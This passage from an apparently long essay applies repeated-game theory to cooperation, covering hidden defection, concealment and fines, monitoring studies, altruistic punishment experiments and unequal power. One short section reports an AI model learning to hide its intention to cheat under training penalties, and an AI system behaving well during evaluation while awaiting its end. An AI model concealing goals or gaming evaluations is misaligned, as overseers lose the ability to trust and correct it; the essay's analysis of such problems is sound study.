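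The post's author uses the case to argue for another motive, identification, in which an agent counts the clone's outcomes as its own. The author distinguishes this from kindness because the agent sees the clone as part of itself. But such an agent makes the same choices as one with a concern weight of 1, so for predicting who will cooperate, identification can be grouped with concern.

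## When defection can be hidden

Two selfish agents can sustain cooperation in the running example if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, but only if each always finds out what the other has done. Often they can't find out. A bad result may come from a dishonest partner or from bad luck, and the agent that gets it may never learn which. A dishonest partner can also deliberately hide what it did.

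### A partner that may not notice

Let p again be the chance of detection. In the simplest case, p is fixed, nobody mistakes cooperation for defection, and B defects forever once it catches A defecting.

If A defects once, it gains 1 immediately. With probability p it then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ). Defecting does not pay if

p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + p). Planning a series of defections doesn't help A, because it faces the same gamble each time it escapes notice.

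Cooperation is in A's interest only if δ, the chance of another round, is high enough. The threshold is 0.5 if B notices every defection, 0.8 if B notices one in four, and about 0.91 if B notices one in ten. A can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, and this number must be at least 1/p, where p is the chance that B notices a defection. A partner that notices one defection in ten can therefore deter A if they expect at least ten more rounds together. Poor detection makes cooperation harder for selfish agents, but on these assumptions a long enough relationship makes up for it.

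### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, dropped the assumption that nobody mistakes cooperation for defection. They modeled a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep the price high. A cartel cooperates at its customers' expense, but its members still face the usual temptation to cheat one another. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that another firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce at the higher, competitive level for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

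In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce, so when the price collapses, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still start the price war, because if they let low prices pass, each firm could overproduce and blame demand, and the cartel would fall apart. Once the other firms expand their output, each firm also does best by expanding its own.

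The running example shows how much agents can lose this way. Suppose that both agents see only a shared result after each round, which is bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects. Let δ be 0.9, so that they expect ten rounds in all. If they could see each other's choices, each would expect a total of 20 from steady cooperation, compared with 10 from steady defection. Suppose instead that they cooperate until the first bad result and then defect forever. Let W be what each expects to earn above the 10 from steady defection. Each gains 1 in the current round, and with probability 0.9 × 0.9 they reach another round still cooperating, so W = 1 + 0.81W, which gives 5.3. Each agent therefore expects a total of 15.3, which is 4.7 less than if choices were visible, because a bad result triggers punishment even when nobody has defected.

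The agents do better with a shorter punishment. If both defect for five rounds after a bad result and then cooperate again, each gets 17.3. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately but loses about 1.08 later, so the threat still deters defection. With a four-round punishment, the later loss would be only 0.95, and both would defect.

Worse evidence can make this kind of punishment useless. Suppose defecting raises the chance of a bad result only from 10% to 15%, as careless coding did with serious bugs in the software project. Then no rule requiring mutual defection after a bad result can deter either agent, however patient they are. Even if both cooperated, they would trigger the punishment two thirds as often as if one defected, so the future cooperation at stake would be worth too little to deter defection.

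Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a general limit of this kind. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, an agent's average gain from a deviation satisfies

gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much an agent's deviation changes the distribution of the evidence, and it is zero if the distribution stays the same. The variance matters because an agent can be rewarded or punished only if its payoff varies. If deviating raises the chance of a bad result from 10% to 50%, detectability is 1.78, but if it raises the chance only to 15%, detectability is 0.028, which is 64 times smaller. With the same variance, the bound then requires 64 times as many expected later rounds for the same incentive. The bound holds even if an impartial mediator collects all the evidence and tells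 each agent what to do.

Agents without a mediator may also disagree about what happened. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, so agents need not know exactly how patient their partners are. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent sees only its own signal and the signals' errors are independent, the only such equilibrium is to defect in every round.

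### Why larger groups need more information

Hume wrote that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) open *Repeated Games with Many Players* with this passage and work out when he was right.

Suppose a single public signal shows each round whether anyone defected, and everyone stops cooperating if someone did. If nobody makes mistakes, group size need not matter, because any defection triggers the punishment. But suppose each member has a 1% chance per round of failing to cooperate by accident. In a group of ten, a deliberate defection still changes the signal about nine times in ten. In a group of a thousand, someone else almost always slips, so a deliberate defection changes the signal only about once in 23,000 rounds.

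Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the information needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to group size if members' patience (δ) stays the same. They also find that collective punishments, such as price wars, hardly ever work in large groups with this kind of noise. These punishments can deter defection only if members' patience grows exponentially with their number.

Random audits do much better. If an inspector checks each member with the same probability every round and penalises only those it finds defecting, a member's incentive to cooperate does not depend on the size of the group. The inspector must, however, carry out a hundred times as many audits for a thousand members as for ten. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this is close to the best any monitoring system could do with the same amount of information.

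The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is an example of a large group that cooperates. It is a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors its members' sales. It can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, and a producer can eventually lose the farm. Members don't seem to obey the rules out of fear that cheating would start a price war. Hume's pessimism about large groups was justified when the only deterrent to cheating is the collapse of the whole project, but he was too pessimistic about groups that can afford inspectors.

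### Reputations that wear away

In the finitely repeated game that Kreps and his colleagues studied, a selfish agent pretends to be a reciprocator because a single early defection would expose it as selfish. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied games in which a single defection does not expose the agent.

The main example fits a seller who stays in business and a series of customers who each buy once. The seller has the same payoffs as in the running example. A customer does best to trust the seller if the chance of honest treatment is above 1/2. The seller may be a committed type that is always honest or an ordinary type that does whatever pays best. Customers see only a noisy public record of past sales.

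Suppose honest service goes badly 10% of the time, cheating goes badly 50% of the time, and customers are 99% sure the seller is committed to honesty. Even if they believe an ordinary seller would always cheat, one bad sale lowers their confidence only to about 95%. An ordinary seller can therefore cheat once and lose almost nothing. But the same reasoning applies at the next sale, and a seller that cheated every time would typically lose its customers' trust in about nine sales.

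An ordinary seller has no reason to be honest every time if customers expect it to be. Customers would then expect the same conduct from both types of seller, so they would learn nothing from a bad sale about which type they faced. Cripps and colleagues show that an ordinary seller must therefore cheat some of the time, that its record will continue to provide evidence of its type, and that customers will almost certainly learn its type eventually.

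This result concerns the long run. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient seller in this position can expect an average payoff close to 2, so a reputation can be worth having for a very long time before it fades. A reputation can also last if customers always have some reason to be unsure about the seller, for example because the business may change hands. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need some such source of new doubt.

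### When the defector chooses how much to hide

In all these models, agents cannot affect the quality of the evidence. In practice, someone who plans to defect can often reduce it by deleting a file, keeping a deal off paper or waiting until the inspector has left.

Economists studying law enforcement long neglected offenders' efforts to avoid detection. Gary Becker revived the subject of law enforcement in 1968 and concluded that the most efficient way to deter crime is to combine large fines with a small chance of detection. If deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, a government can catch fewer offenders, raise the fine to compensate, and save money on police. Arun Malik qualified this conclusion in 1990 by pointing out that offenders who face a larger fine will spend more on avoiding it. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) built a broader account on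 the same point, that a penalty discourages people from committing an offence but encourages those who still commit it to hide it better.

Suppose a defector can spend an amount x on hiding, which reduces the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.5e^(−x). If the fine is F, the expected fine is 0.5Fe^(−x), and the defector's total expected loss is x + 0.5Fe^(−x). Spending slightly more on hiding reduces the expected fine by 0.5Fe^(−x) per unit spent, so it is worthwhile as long as the expected fine is above 1. The defector therefore increases x until the expected fine has fallen to 1, at x = ln(F/2).

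| Fine | Spent on hiding | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Total cost of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 1 | 4.91 |
| 1,000 | 6.21 | 0.001 | 1 | 7.21 |

A defector that cannot hide its defection would lose 5 on average with a fine of 10, and 50 with a fine of 100. If it can hide, raising the fine from 10 to 100 raises the cost of defecting from 2.61 to only 4.91.

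The larger fine does deter more. An agent that would gain 3 by defecting will do so if the fine is 10 but not if it is 100. But to deter an agent that would gain G, the fine must exceed 2e^(G−1), so each extra unit of gain multiplies the necessary fine by about 2.7. A gain of 3 requires a fine of about 15, and a gain of 5 requires about 109. If agents could not hide defection, fines of 6 and 10 would be enough.

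Agents with more to gain than 4.91 will defect even when the fine is 100, and the authority will then catch one in a hundred of them instead of one in ten. Hiding also weakens the other sources of enforcement. A partner that relies on permanent retaliation needs a δ of about 0.91 when it notices one defection in ten, and about 0.99 when it notices one in a hundred. The money spent on hiding is wasted, since nobody receives it.

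These numbers depend on how well hiding works, and the formula favors the defector because a defector that puts in enough effort can make detection as unlikely as it wants. Where some chance of detection always remains, large fines regain much of their deterrent effect.

### Penalties for the cover-up

Lawmakers have often punished concealment as well as the offense it hides. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its client Enron. (The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions.) Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after the verdict, and in January 2003 the United States Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction.

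Sanchirico thinks penalties for concealment are a relatively weak remedy, because people can also hide the concealment. A penalty for shredding documents encourages those who still shred them to hide the shredding, and a penalty for that encourages a further layer of concealment. To discourage every layer, the law would have to punish each one more severely than the last. No court could tell the layers apart reliably enough to do this, and the federal sentencing guidelines of the time pointed towards lower penalties for later layers.

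Some forms of avoidance also can't be penalized. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of people who never create incriminating evidence. If the law punishes shredding documents, offenders may write less down instead. The paper argues that deterring some kinds of avoidance may therefore neither reduce avoidance overall nor deter more of the underlying crimes.

Sanchirico would put more effort into making concealment less effective. For instance, investigators can bar a witness from using private notes during questioning, which makes a detailed false story harder to keep straight. They can also offer deals to employees who come forward, so that some will secretly keep copies of documents their employer wants to destroy.

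In the example above, suppose that such measures make each unit of hiding half as effective, so that detection falls only to 0.5e^(−x/2). With a fine of 10, the total cost of defecting rises from 2.61 to 3.83. This deters someone who would gain 3 from defecting, without a larger fine, and the authority now catches one in five of those who still defect instead of one in ten. Those defectors spend slightly more on hiding, 1.83 instead of 1.61. Sanchirico warns that simply making concealment harder can lead people to put more effort into it, so the rules have to reduce what an additional unit of effort achieves.

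### Pollution on unmonitored days

It is hard to measure how often people defect when nobody is watching, but Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a way to do it with satellites. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, and a county that exceeds the limits faces costly restrictions on its factories and may lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, on dates the EPA publishes in advance.

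Zou compared satellite readings around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on the other five days of each six-day cycle, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle, so few natural causes could produce this pattern. The gap was absent around sites that took samples every day, and it disappeared around 490 sites after they closed during the period.

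The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it varied widely. It was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when recent pollution had been well below the limit. People apparently cut pollution on monitored days mainly when their county risked exceeding the limit.

It is less clear who was responsible for the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Individual factories do not usually see last month's readings, and in a county with many polluters one factory could do little alone. Local governments do see the readings and have a lot to lose. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. This is suggestive, but the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so it cannot explain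 the whole gap.

A government can also arrange for the monitor not to run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors tended to stop working on days when local officials expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved similarly.

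Cities may also influence the people who operate the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports a clear drop in measured air pollution around the time Chinese cities signed contracts with the firms running their monitoring stations. We would expect such a drop if the contracts bought favourable readings, though the timing alone does not rule out that the air became cleaner.

The gap around sites that took samples every third day was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so monitoring is not necessarily useless, although Zou warns that polluters can still exploit that schedule. The studies do show that assuming a fixed detection probability can be misleading. Inspecting one day in six at random would give p = 1/6 for a one-day offence, but if the dates are public, a polluter that can choose its days faces p = 0.

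### Audits, leniency and rewards for disclosure

Better-designed enforcement can address much of this. Random audits are the simplest option, since nobody can plan around a date they don't know. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer. In the hiding example, suppose unannounced checks catch at least one defection in twenty whatever the defector does. A fine of 100 then costs the defector 7.30 instead of 4.91, and deterring a gain of 5 takes a fine of 54 instead of 109.

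Rules can also make hiding unprofitable. In an interview with Resources, Zou said that when a power plant's monitor misses too many readings, the EPA's Acid Rain Program fills each gap with the highest value from the recent past. A plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high, and Zou reported that very few readings go missing.

Reducing the fine for defectors who confess can prevent spending on concealment, but it cannot improve deterrence, because a defector will confess only if that leaves him at least as well off as hiding. With a fine of 10, a defector who gains 3 spends 1.61 on hiding, pays an expected fine of 1 and keeps 0.39. If the authority offers a reduced fine of 2.60 for confessing, he will accept, because hiding costs him 2.61 in total. The authority then learns of the defection, nobody spends anything on concealment, and deterrence is almost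 unchanged. A reduced fine of 1 would weaken deterrence, because agents who stood to gain 2 and had previously been deterred would defect and then confess.

Leniency is a stronger deterrent to defectors who work together than to a lone defector, who has no accomplice to fear. Each member of a group has to worry that the others will confess first, which makes it riskier to join. Sanchirico's employees with their secret copies are an example.

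Concealment is a problem in AI training too. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for stating an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating.

Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, argues that any training that punishes a system for revealing unwanted goals gives it a reason to conceal them. He proposes that developers make honesty the better choice for the system. If it reports a risky tendency, for example, they should respond with temporary restrictions and further tests before considering deleting or retraining it. They should also count a voluntary report of conflicting goals as a success for transparency.

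Cano offers this as a criterion for designing systems but does not test it. The proposal faces the same difficulty as leniency for a lone defector. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' will report them only if it expects to do better by reporting than by hiding. If the goals are dangerous, developers may be unable to promise that safely, because they might have to leave the system some chance of pursuing them. The proposal is more convincing for milder problems, such as uncertainty or a bad habit, where the system loses little from being corrected.

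### Concern, real and feigned

Penalties deter defection by punishing it, while concern for others reduces the wish to defect and so the reason to hide it. Suppose an agent gains 3 by defecting and its partner loses 6. If the agent is selfish and can hide, only a fine of about 15 will deter it. An agent with a concern weight w of 1/4 subtracts a quarter of its partner's loss, so it values the defection at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and a fine of 3.3 is enough. Above w = 1/2, as before, no fine is necessary.

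Concern also reduces the losses from false alarms. In the repeated game where a bad result follows cooperation 10% of the time, selfish agents needed a five-round punishment and got 17.3 each. Two agents with w = 1/4 are less tempted to defect, and they dislike the punishment more because it hurts them both, so two rounds are enough and each gets 18.5. With w above 1/2, they can ignore bad results and get the full 20. Modest concern can therefore be very useful to people who rely mainly on penalties.

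Defenders of enforcement can rightly reply that agents can fake concern. If agents ignore bad results because they trust one another to care, a selfish agent that pretends to care can take 3 in every round while its partners blame bad luck. Cano similarly points out that during an evaluation, an AI system that shares its developers' goals may behave just like one that is waiting for the evaluation to end.

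The theorem about fading reputations applies to a pretender that keeps taking small hidden gains. Its results will be slightly worse than those of an agent that really cares, and partners who keep good records will eventually notice. But they will notice only if the pretender cheats often and its cheating leaves some trace in the evidence. If a pretender behaves perfectly until one very large opportunity arises, its record before then will be identical to an honest agent's.

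## Who pays to punish, and what penalties do to concern

Catching a defector deters nobody unless someone punishes the defector, and punishment usually involves some risk or expense. Retaliation can start a feud, a worker who reports a colleague makes an enemy, and inspectors have to be paid.

### Leaving the punishment to others

Suppose ten agents share a project and one keeps defecting, so that each of the other nine loses 0.4. Any of the nine could stop the defector by giving up 1 to punish it. That would save the nine 3.6 in total, but the punisher would save only 0.4 for itself. A selfish agent will therefore leave the punishing to someone else, and if all nine are selfish, nobody punishes. This is second-order free-riding, a further social dilemma in which an agent cooperates but leaves it to others to punish defectors.

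Concern for others can supply the missing motive to punish. The punisher's eight colleagues gain 3.2 in total, so if the punishment takes 1.5 from the defector, the others gain 1.7 overall. An agent with a concern weight w above about 0.35 will therefore give up the 1 needed to punish if nobody else does, though it would still prefer someone else to do it.

*Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes how second-order free-riding can undermine cooperation over many generations. While most of a population punishes, defectors do badly and stay rare. But an agent that contributes without punishing does as well as a punisher, and slightly better whenever a defector appears. Such agents can spread until too few punishers are left to hold defectors back. Punishers also have trouble becoming established, because a few punishers among many defectors would have to punish almost everyone they met.

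A group could also punish those who fail to punish, but that too requires a sacrifice from someone, so the same problem recurs at every level. Sigmund adds that experiments had found no evidence of people doing this. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, relied instead on the fact that cooperating always requires a sacrifice, whereas punishing requires one only when there is someone to punish. Punishers are therefore at only a small disadvantage where defectors are rare, and competition between groups can make up for it. This explains how punishment lasts better than it explains how punishment begins. Sigmund describes one possible beginning, in models where agents can stay out of a joint project. Defectors then have no one left to exploit, and small groups of cooperators who punish can establish themselves.

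### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish strangers. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Students could keep the money or contribute any part to a common project, which paid each of the four members 0.4 units for every unit contributed. Contributing a unit cost a student 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 between them. The ratio of cost to benefit is the same as in the running example, so anyone with w above 1/2 should have contributed everything. If all four did so, each ended the round with 32 units. If three contributed everything and one contributed nothing, the free rider ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

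The students played six rounds with the option to punish and six without it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had contributed and could then reduce anyone's earnings by 3 units for each unit they paid. Fehr and Gächter formed new groups after every round, and nobody met the same person twice. A selfish student would never have punished, because it cost money and any improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit other people.

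Many students punished anyway, mostly targeting people who had contributed little. This behaviour came to be known as *altruistic punishment*. According to Sigmund, average contributions began at slightly over half of the money without punishment and close to 60% with it. The gap then widened, and by the last round about three quarters of the students contributed 5 units or less without punishment, while about three quarters contributed at least 15 with it.

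Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *Justine Effect*, players without the option to punish cut their average contribution from 10.98 Czech crowns to 2.98 over six rounds, while players with the option raised theirs from 11.06 to 12.38. But Sigmund points out that average income in Fehr and Gächter's experiment was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it, because the fines and the cost of imposing them used up the gains from higher contributions. Punishment should become cheaper as defectors learn to contribute and need punishing less often.

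### Is it concern or anger?

If punishment sustains cooperation and selfish people never punish at their own expense, then enforcement appears to depend on people who are not selfish. This is a serious objection to the view that penalties make other motives unnecessary. However, punishers care about other people's payoffs but may want some of them to be lower, so they are not necessarily kind.

A kind person would have had to be fairly optimistic about the effects of punishment to use it. For a student with w = 1/2, spending 1 unit to take 3 from a free rider would be worthwhile only if it led the free rider to contribute more than 8 extra units to later groups, with at most five rounds left.

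In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) ruled out reform as a motive by hiding all punishments until the session had ended. Subjects still punished, and cooperated as much as those who saw the punishments after each round. Fudenberg and Pathak concluded that people enjoy punishing, counting anger and a desire for retribution as part of enjoyment. Fehr and Gächter also thought anger at free riders drove their own results.

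Envy might be enough to motivate some punishment, but it can't explain all of it. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated agents that disliked earning less than group members who had contributed no more than they had. Starting from a population that never punished, the agents evolved to spend about 0.2 units on punishment for every unit by which someone else had contributed less, which closely matches what Fehr and Gächter's students spent. But in an experiment that Hwang and Bowles (2012) describe in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, punishing cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so nobody could catch up with a free rider by punishing. The game was played only once, yet 60% of cooperators punished defectors.

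Defenders of enforcement have other explanations. People may punish to earn a good reputation, since others often take a willingness to punish as a sign of social responsibility. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, note that this can solve the second-order problem if people gain more from a good reputation than they lose by punishing. In an experiment that Sigmund reviews, players who could also withhold later help from free riders punished less, targeted their punishment more accurately and contributed more. Players lose nothing by withholding help under norms that excuse it, such as stern judging.

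Reputation cannot have motivated Fehr and Gächter's students directly. Elster (2005) explains that the experiment was made anonymous, with no repeated encounters, to exclude such motives. But the students' anger could still have come from living in a world where a reputation for standing up to cheats is valuable.

Institutions can punish defectors without relying on anger. If each of the ten members of the project pays 0.1 into a fund, the group can hire someone to punish the defector. Each cooperator then pays 0.1 to save 0.4, so selfish members have good reason to sign an agreement that binds them all. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that if payments are due in advance, the group can spot non-payers before anyone defects. The maple syrup federation works roughly this way, and its inspectors don't need to feel hostile towards a farmer with undeclared barrels. Someone still has to set up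 the fund and make sure the inspectors do their job, but supervising a few inspectors is easier than persuading every member to punish.

The experiments therefore show that voluntary, anonymous punishment depends on motives other than self-interest. Those motives may not include concern for others' welfare, and other kinds of enforcement may work through self-interest alone.

### Punishing the cooperators

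Willingness to punish can also harm cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat, this time keeping groups together for ten rounds. In every city, some students punished group members who had contributed at least as much as they had. In some cities, they punished these members as harshly as they punished free riders.

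| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students contributed less in cities where they punished cooperators more. Free riders in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because contributing more would not have protected them from it.

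Revenge explains part of this. Students who had lost money to punishment in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, and cooperators were the people most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues found a clear link when they pooled the cities, but it was statistically strong in only seven of them. Cooperators also suffered more punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so other differences between the countries could explain it, but it fits the idea that people take revenge less when they trust courts and police to be fair. If so, informal punishment works best alongside good courts and cannot be relied on to replace them.

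Punishers may also enforce a harmful norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. In one version, people contributed an average of 1.6 units per round without punishment and 5.6 with it.

Many people don't punish at all. In *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, a reanalysis of the 16-city data, 23 of the 56 students in Boston never punished anyone, and 25 punished only free riders. Boston had the highest average contributions of any city, so a group can cooperate very well while many of its members leave the punishing to others.

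### Why kindness can weaken a threat

A parent who can't bear to see a child go without will find it hard to enforce a rule about pocket money. Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark modeled this problem in 1988 and showed that more altruism between two family members who deal with each other repeatedly can reduce their welfare.

With the running example's payoffs, concern always makes cooperation easier to sustain. Grim trigger, the threat of permanent defection, sustains cooperation between selfish agents only if δ is at least 1/2. If both agents have a w of 1/4, the minimum δ falls to about 0.29.

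A small change in the payoffs reverses this. Suppose a lone cooperator gets 0.5 instead of 0. Two selfish agents can still sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2, and get a total of 4 per round. Now suppose A's w is 0.4. If its partner cooperates, A values defecting at 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 and cooperating at 2.8, so it is still tempted to defect. But if its partner defects, A values cooperating at 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 and defecting at only 1.4, so it would rather be exploited than punish. A partner who knows this can ignore the threat of permanent defection and take 3 in every round, which leaves A with 0.5 and reduces the total to 3.5.

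The problem arises when w is between 1/4 and 2/3. Below that range, A would carry out its threat, and above it, two such agents would cooperate without threats. Within the range, patient agents can no longer rely on the simple punishment, but they may still find a shorter one that A would carry out because cooperation resumes afterwards.

Hwang and Bowles found a similar dip in groups whose members punish out of resentment. In their model, each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which lowers their own payoff by half the effort squared. Suppose a group has ten members, and each unit of effort raises every member's payoff by 0.25. The group does best if everyone gives 1, but selfish members who fear no punishment give only 0.25. Suppose also that members resent anyone who gives less than 1/2, and put a weight of 0.2 on this resentment.

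If the members have no altruism, they punish anyone who gives less than 1/2, so everyone gives exactly that. If they instead put a weight of 0.1 on the average payoff of the others, this goodwill cancels the resentment unless someone gives less than 1/4. Everyone then gives 1/4, the same as selfish people who fear no punishment. Contributions rise again as the weight increases, but return to 1/2 only when it reaches 1.

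Some evidence suggests that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing. The effect is small, and the model probably exaggerates its importance by assuming that people punish only for retribution. Hwang and Bowles accept that altruism could strengthen punishment if people were angry on behalf of the victims, or punished to change the defector's behaviour. The agent with w above 0.35 in the shared project is an example. They also suggest that a group might do better if its altruists and punishers were different people. An agent's kindness matters even less when a court or a contract imposes the penalty, because the injured party doesn't have to carry out the threat.

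### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties may also weaken people's existing concern for others. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed at about that level after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

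One explanation is that parents came to see lateness as a service they were paying for. A parent might value an extra half hour at 12 shekels and avoiding the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting at 15, so she arrives on time. If the 10-shekel fine removes her guilt, she will come late and pay. A fine of 20 would have kept her punctual, but out of self-interest.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation that doesn't involve concern. The original agreement with the parents was an incomplete contract, because it did not specify what would happen if they came late. A cautious parent might have feared that the centre would eventually refuse to take her child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming, and she would still have believed this after the fine ended. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it covered only six centres with fines. But a study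 in Norway found a similar effect. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients stayed in hospital longer when the owners of care homes faced fines for delaying their discharge.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld looked more directly at how people react to control. One subject, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another subject, the principal. The principal got 2 points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum transfer or set no minimum.

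| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when free | Average given when the principal required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A required minimum of 5 ensured that even the most selfish agents gave the principal something, but it halved the average gift. Many agents took it as a sign of distrust. When Falk and Kosfeld set a minimum of 10 themselves, agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum, so the principal's decision to impose it was part of what offended them.

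The size of the effect is less certain. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 subjects. They largely confirmed that control reduces some people's willingness to give, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give something. A principal who doesn't know whether an agent is selfish may therefore do no worse by requiring a minimum.

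### Habits that outlast enforcement

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found the opposite effect in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Their subjects first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For some, the chance of another round was 7/8, so the threat of retaliation could sustain cooperation. For others it was 1/8, and most learned to defect. All of them then played one-shot games with strangers, where generosity could not protect them from later retaliation or improve their reputation.

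Participants from the cooperative environment were more generous and trusting in the one-shot games, and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that people make a habit of behaviour that usually benefits them, and then follow the habit even where it doesn't.

Subjects in this experiment were never fined, but Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand obtained a similar result in 2017 with penalties from a central authority, which suggests that the effect does not depend only on having pleasant partners. People who had played under an institution that punished selfishness effectively later gave more to a stranger than people who had played under a weak one, but they were no more willing to punish others themselves. Good institutions may therefore make citizens more generous without making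 them more willing to punish selfishness, so it is important to keep the institutions.

A penalty's effect on concern seems to depend heavily on whether the penalty works. The Haifa fine was too small to stop parents from coming late, so lateness increased. In the experiments by Rand and his colleagues, the incentives were strong enough to make cooperation normal, and people continued to expect it afterward. Falk and Kosfeld's results fit this pattern, since the harm from control almost disappeared when the minimum rose from 5 to 20.

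The effect of a penalty also depends on who imposes it and what people think it means. An agent can easily take a minimum requirement as an insult if the principal chose it for that agent in particular. A rule that applies to everyone need not imply that anyone is untrustworthy, and it can reassure people who would like to cooperate but are afraid of being the only ones.

These experiments differ in too many ways to establish either condition firmly. The day-care study and Falk and Kosfeld's experiment measured the behaviour that the penalty or minimum was meant to improve, while Rand and his colleagues measured generosity in a new setting, shortly after the incentives ended. A habit learned in one session might fade after a few meetings with defectors. It might also be only a habit of giving, without concern for the recipient.

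## When one party is much stronger

Retaliation, boycotts and fines all work by making a defector worse off. A strong enough agent can ignore them, because its partner can't hurt it, other partners can't do without it and no court can make it pay. Cooperation then depends on the stronger party having some other reason not to exploit the weaker one.

### Hobbes and Hume on equality

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes claims that people are nearly equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even the strong therefore have reason to want peace. Hobbes also accepted that without this near equality, power can itself give a right to rule. In chapter 31, he bases God's right to rule on irresistible power, not on any gratitude people owe for having been created.

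In his *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could not own anything we wanted. He wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality".

Hume thought that people stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to throw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity". His account therefore leaves the weak to rely on the kindness of the strong, which failed in his own example.

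### An example with unequal partners

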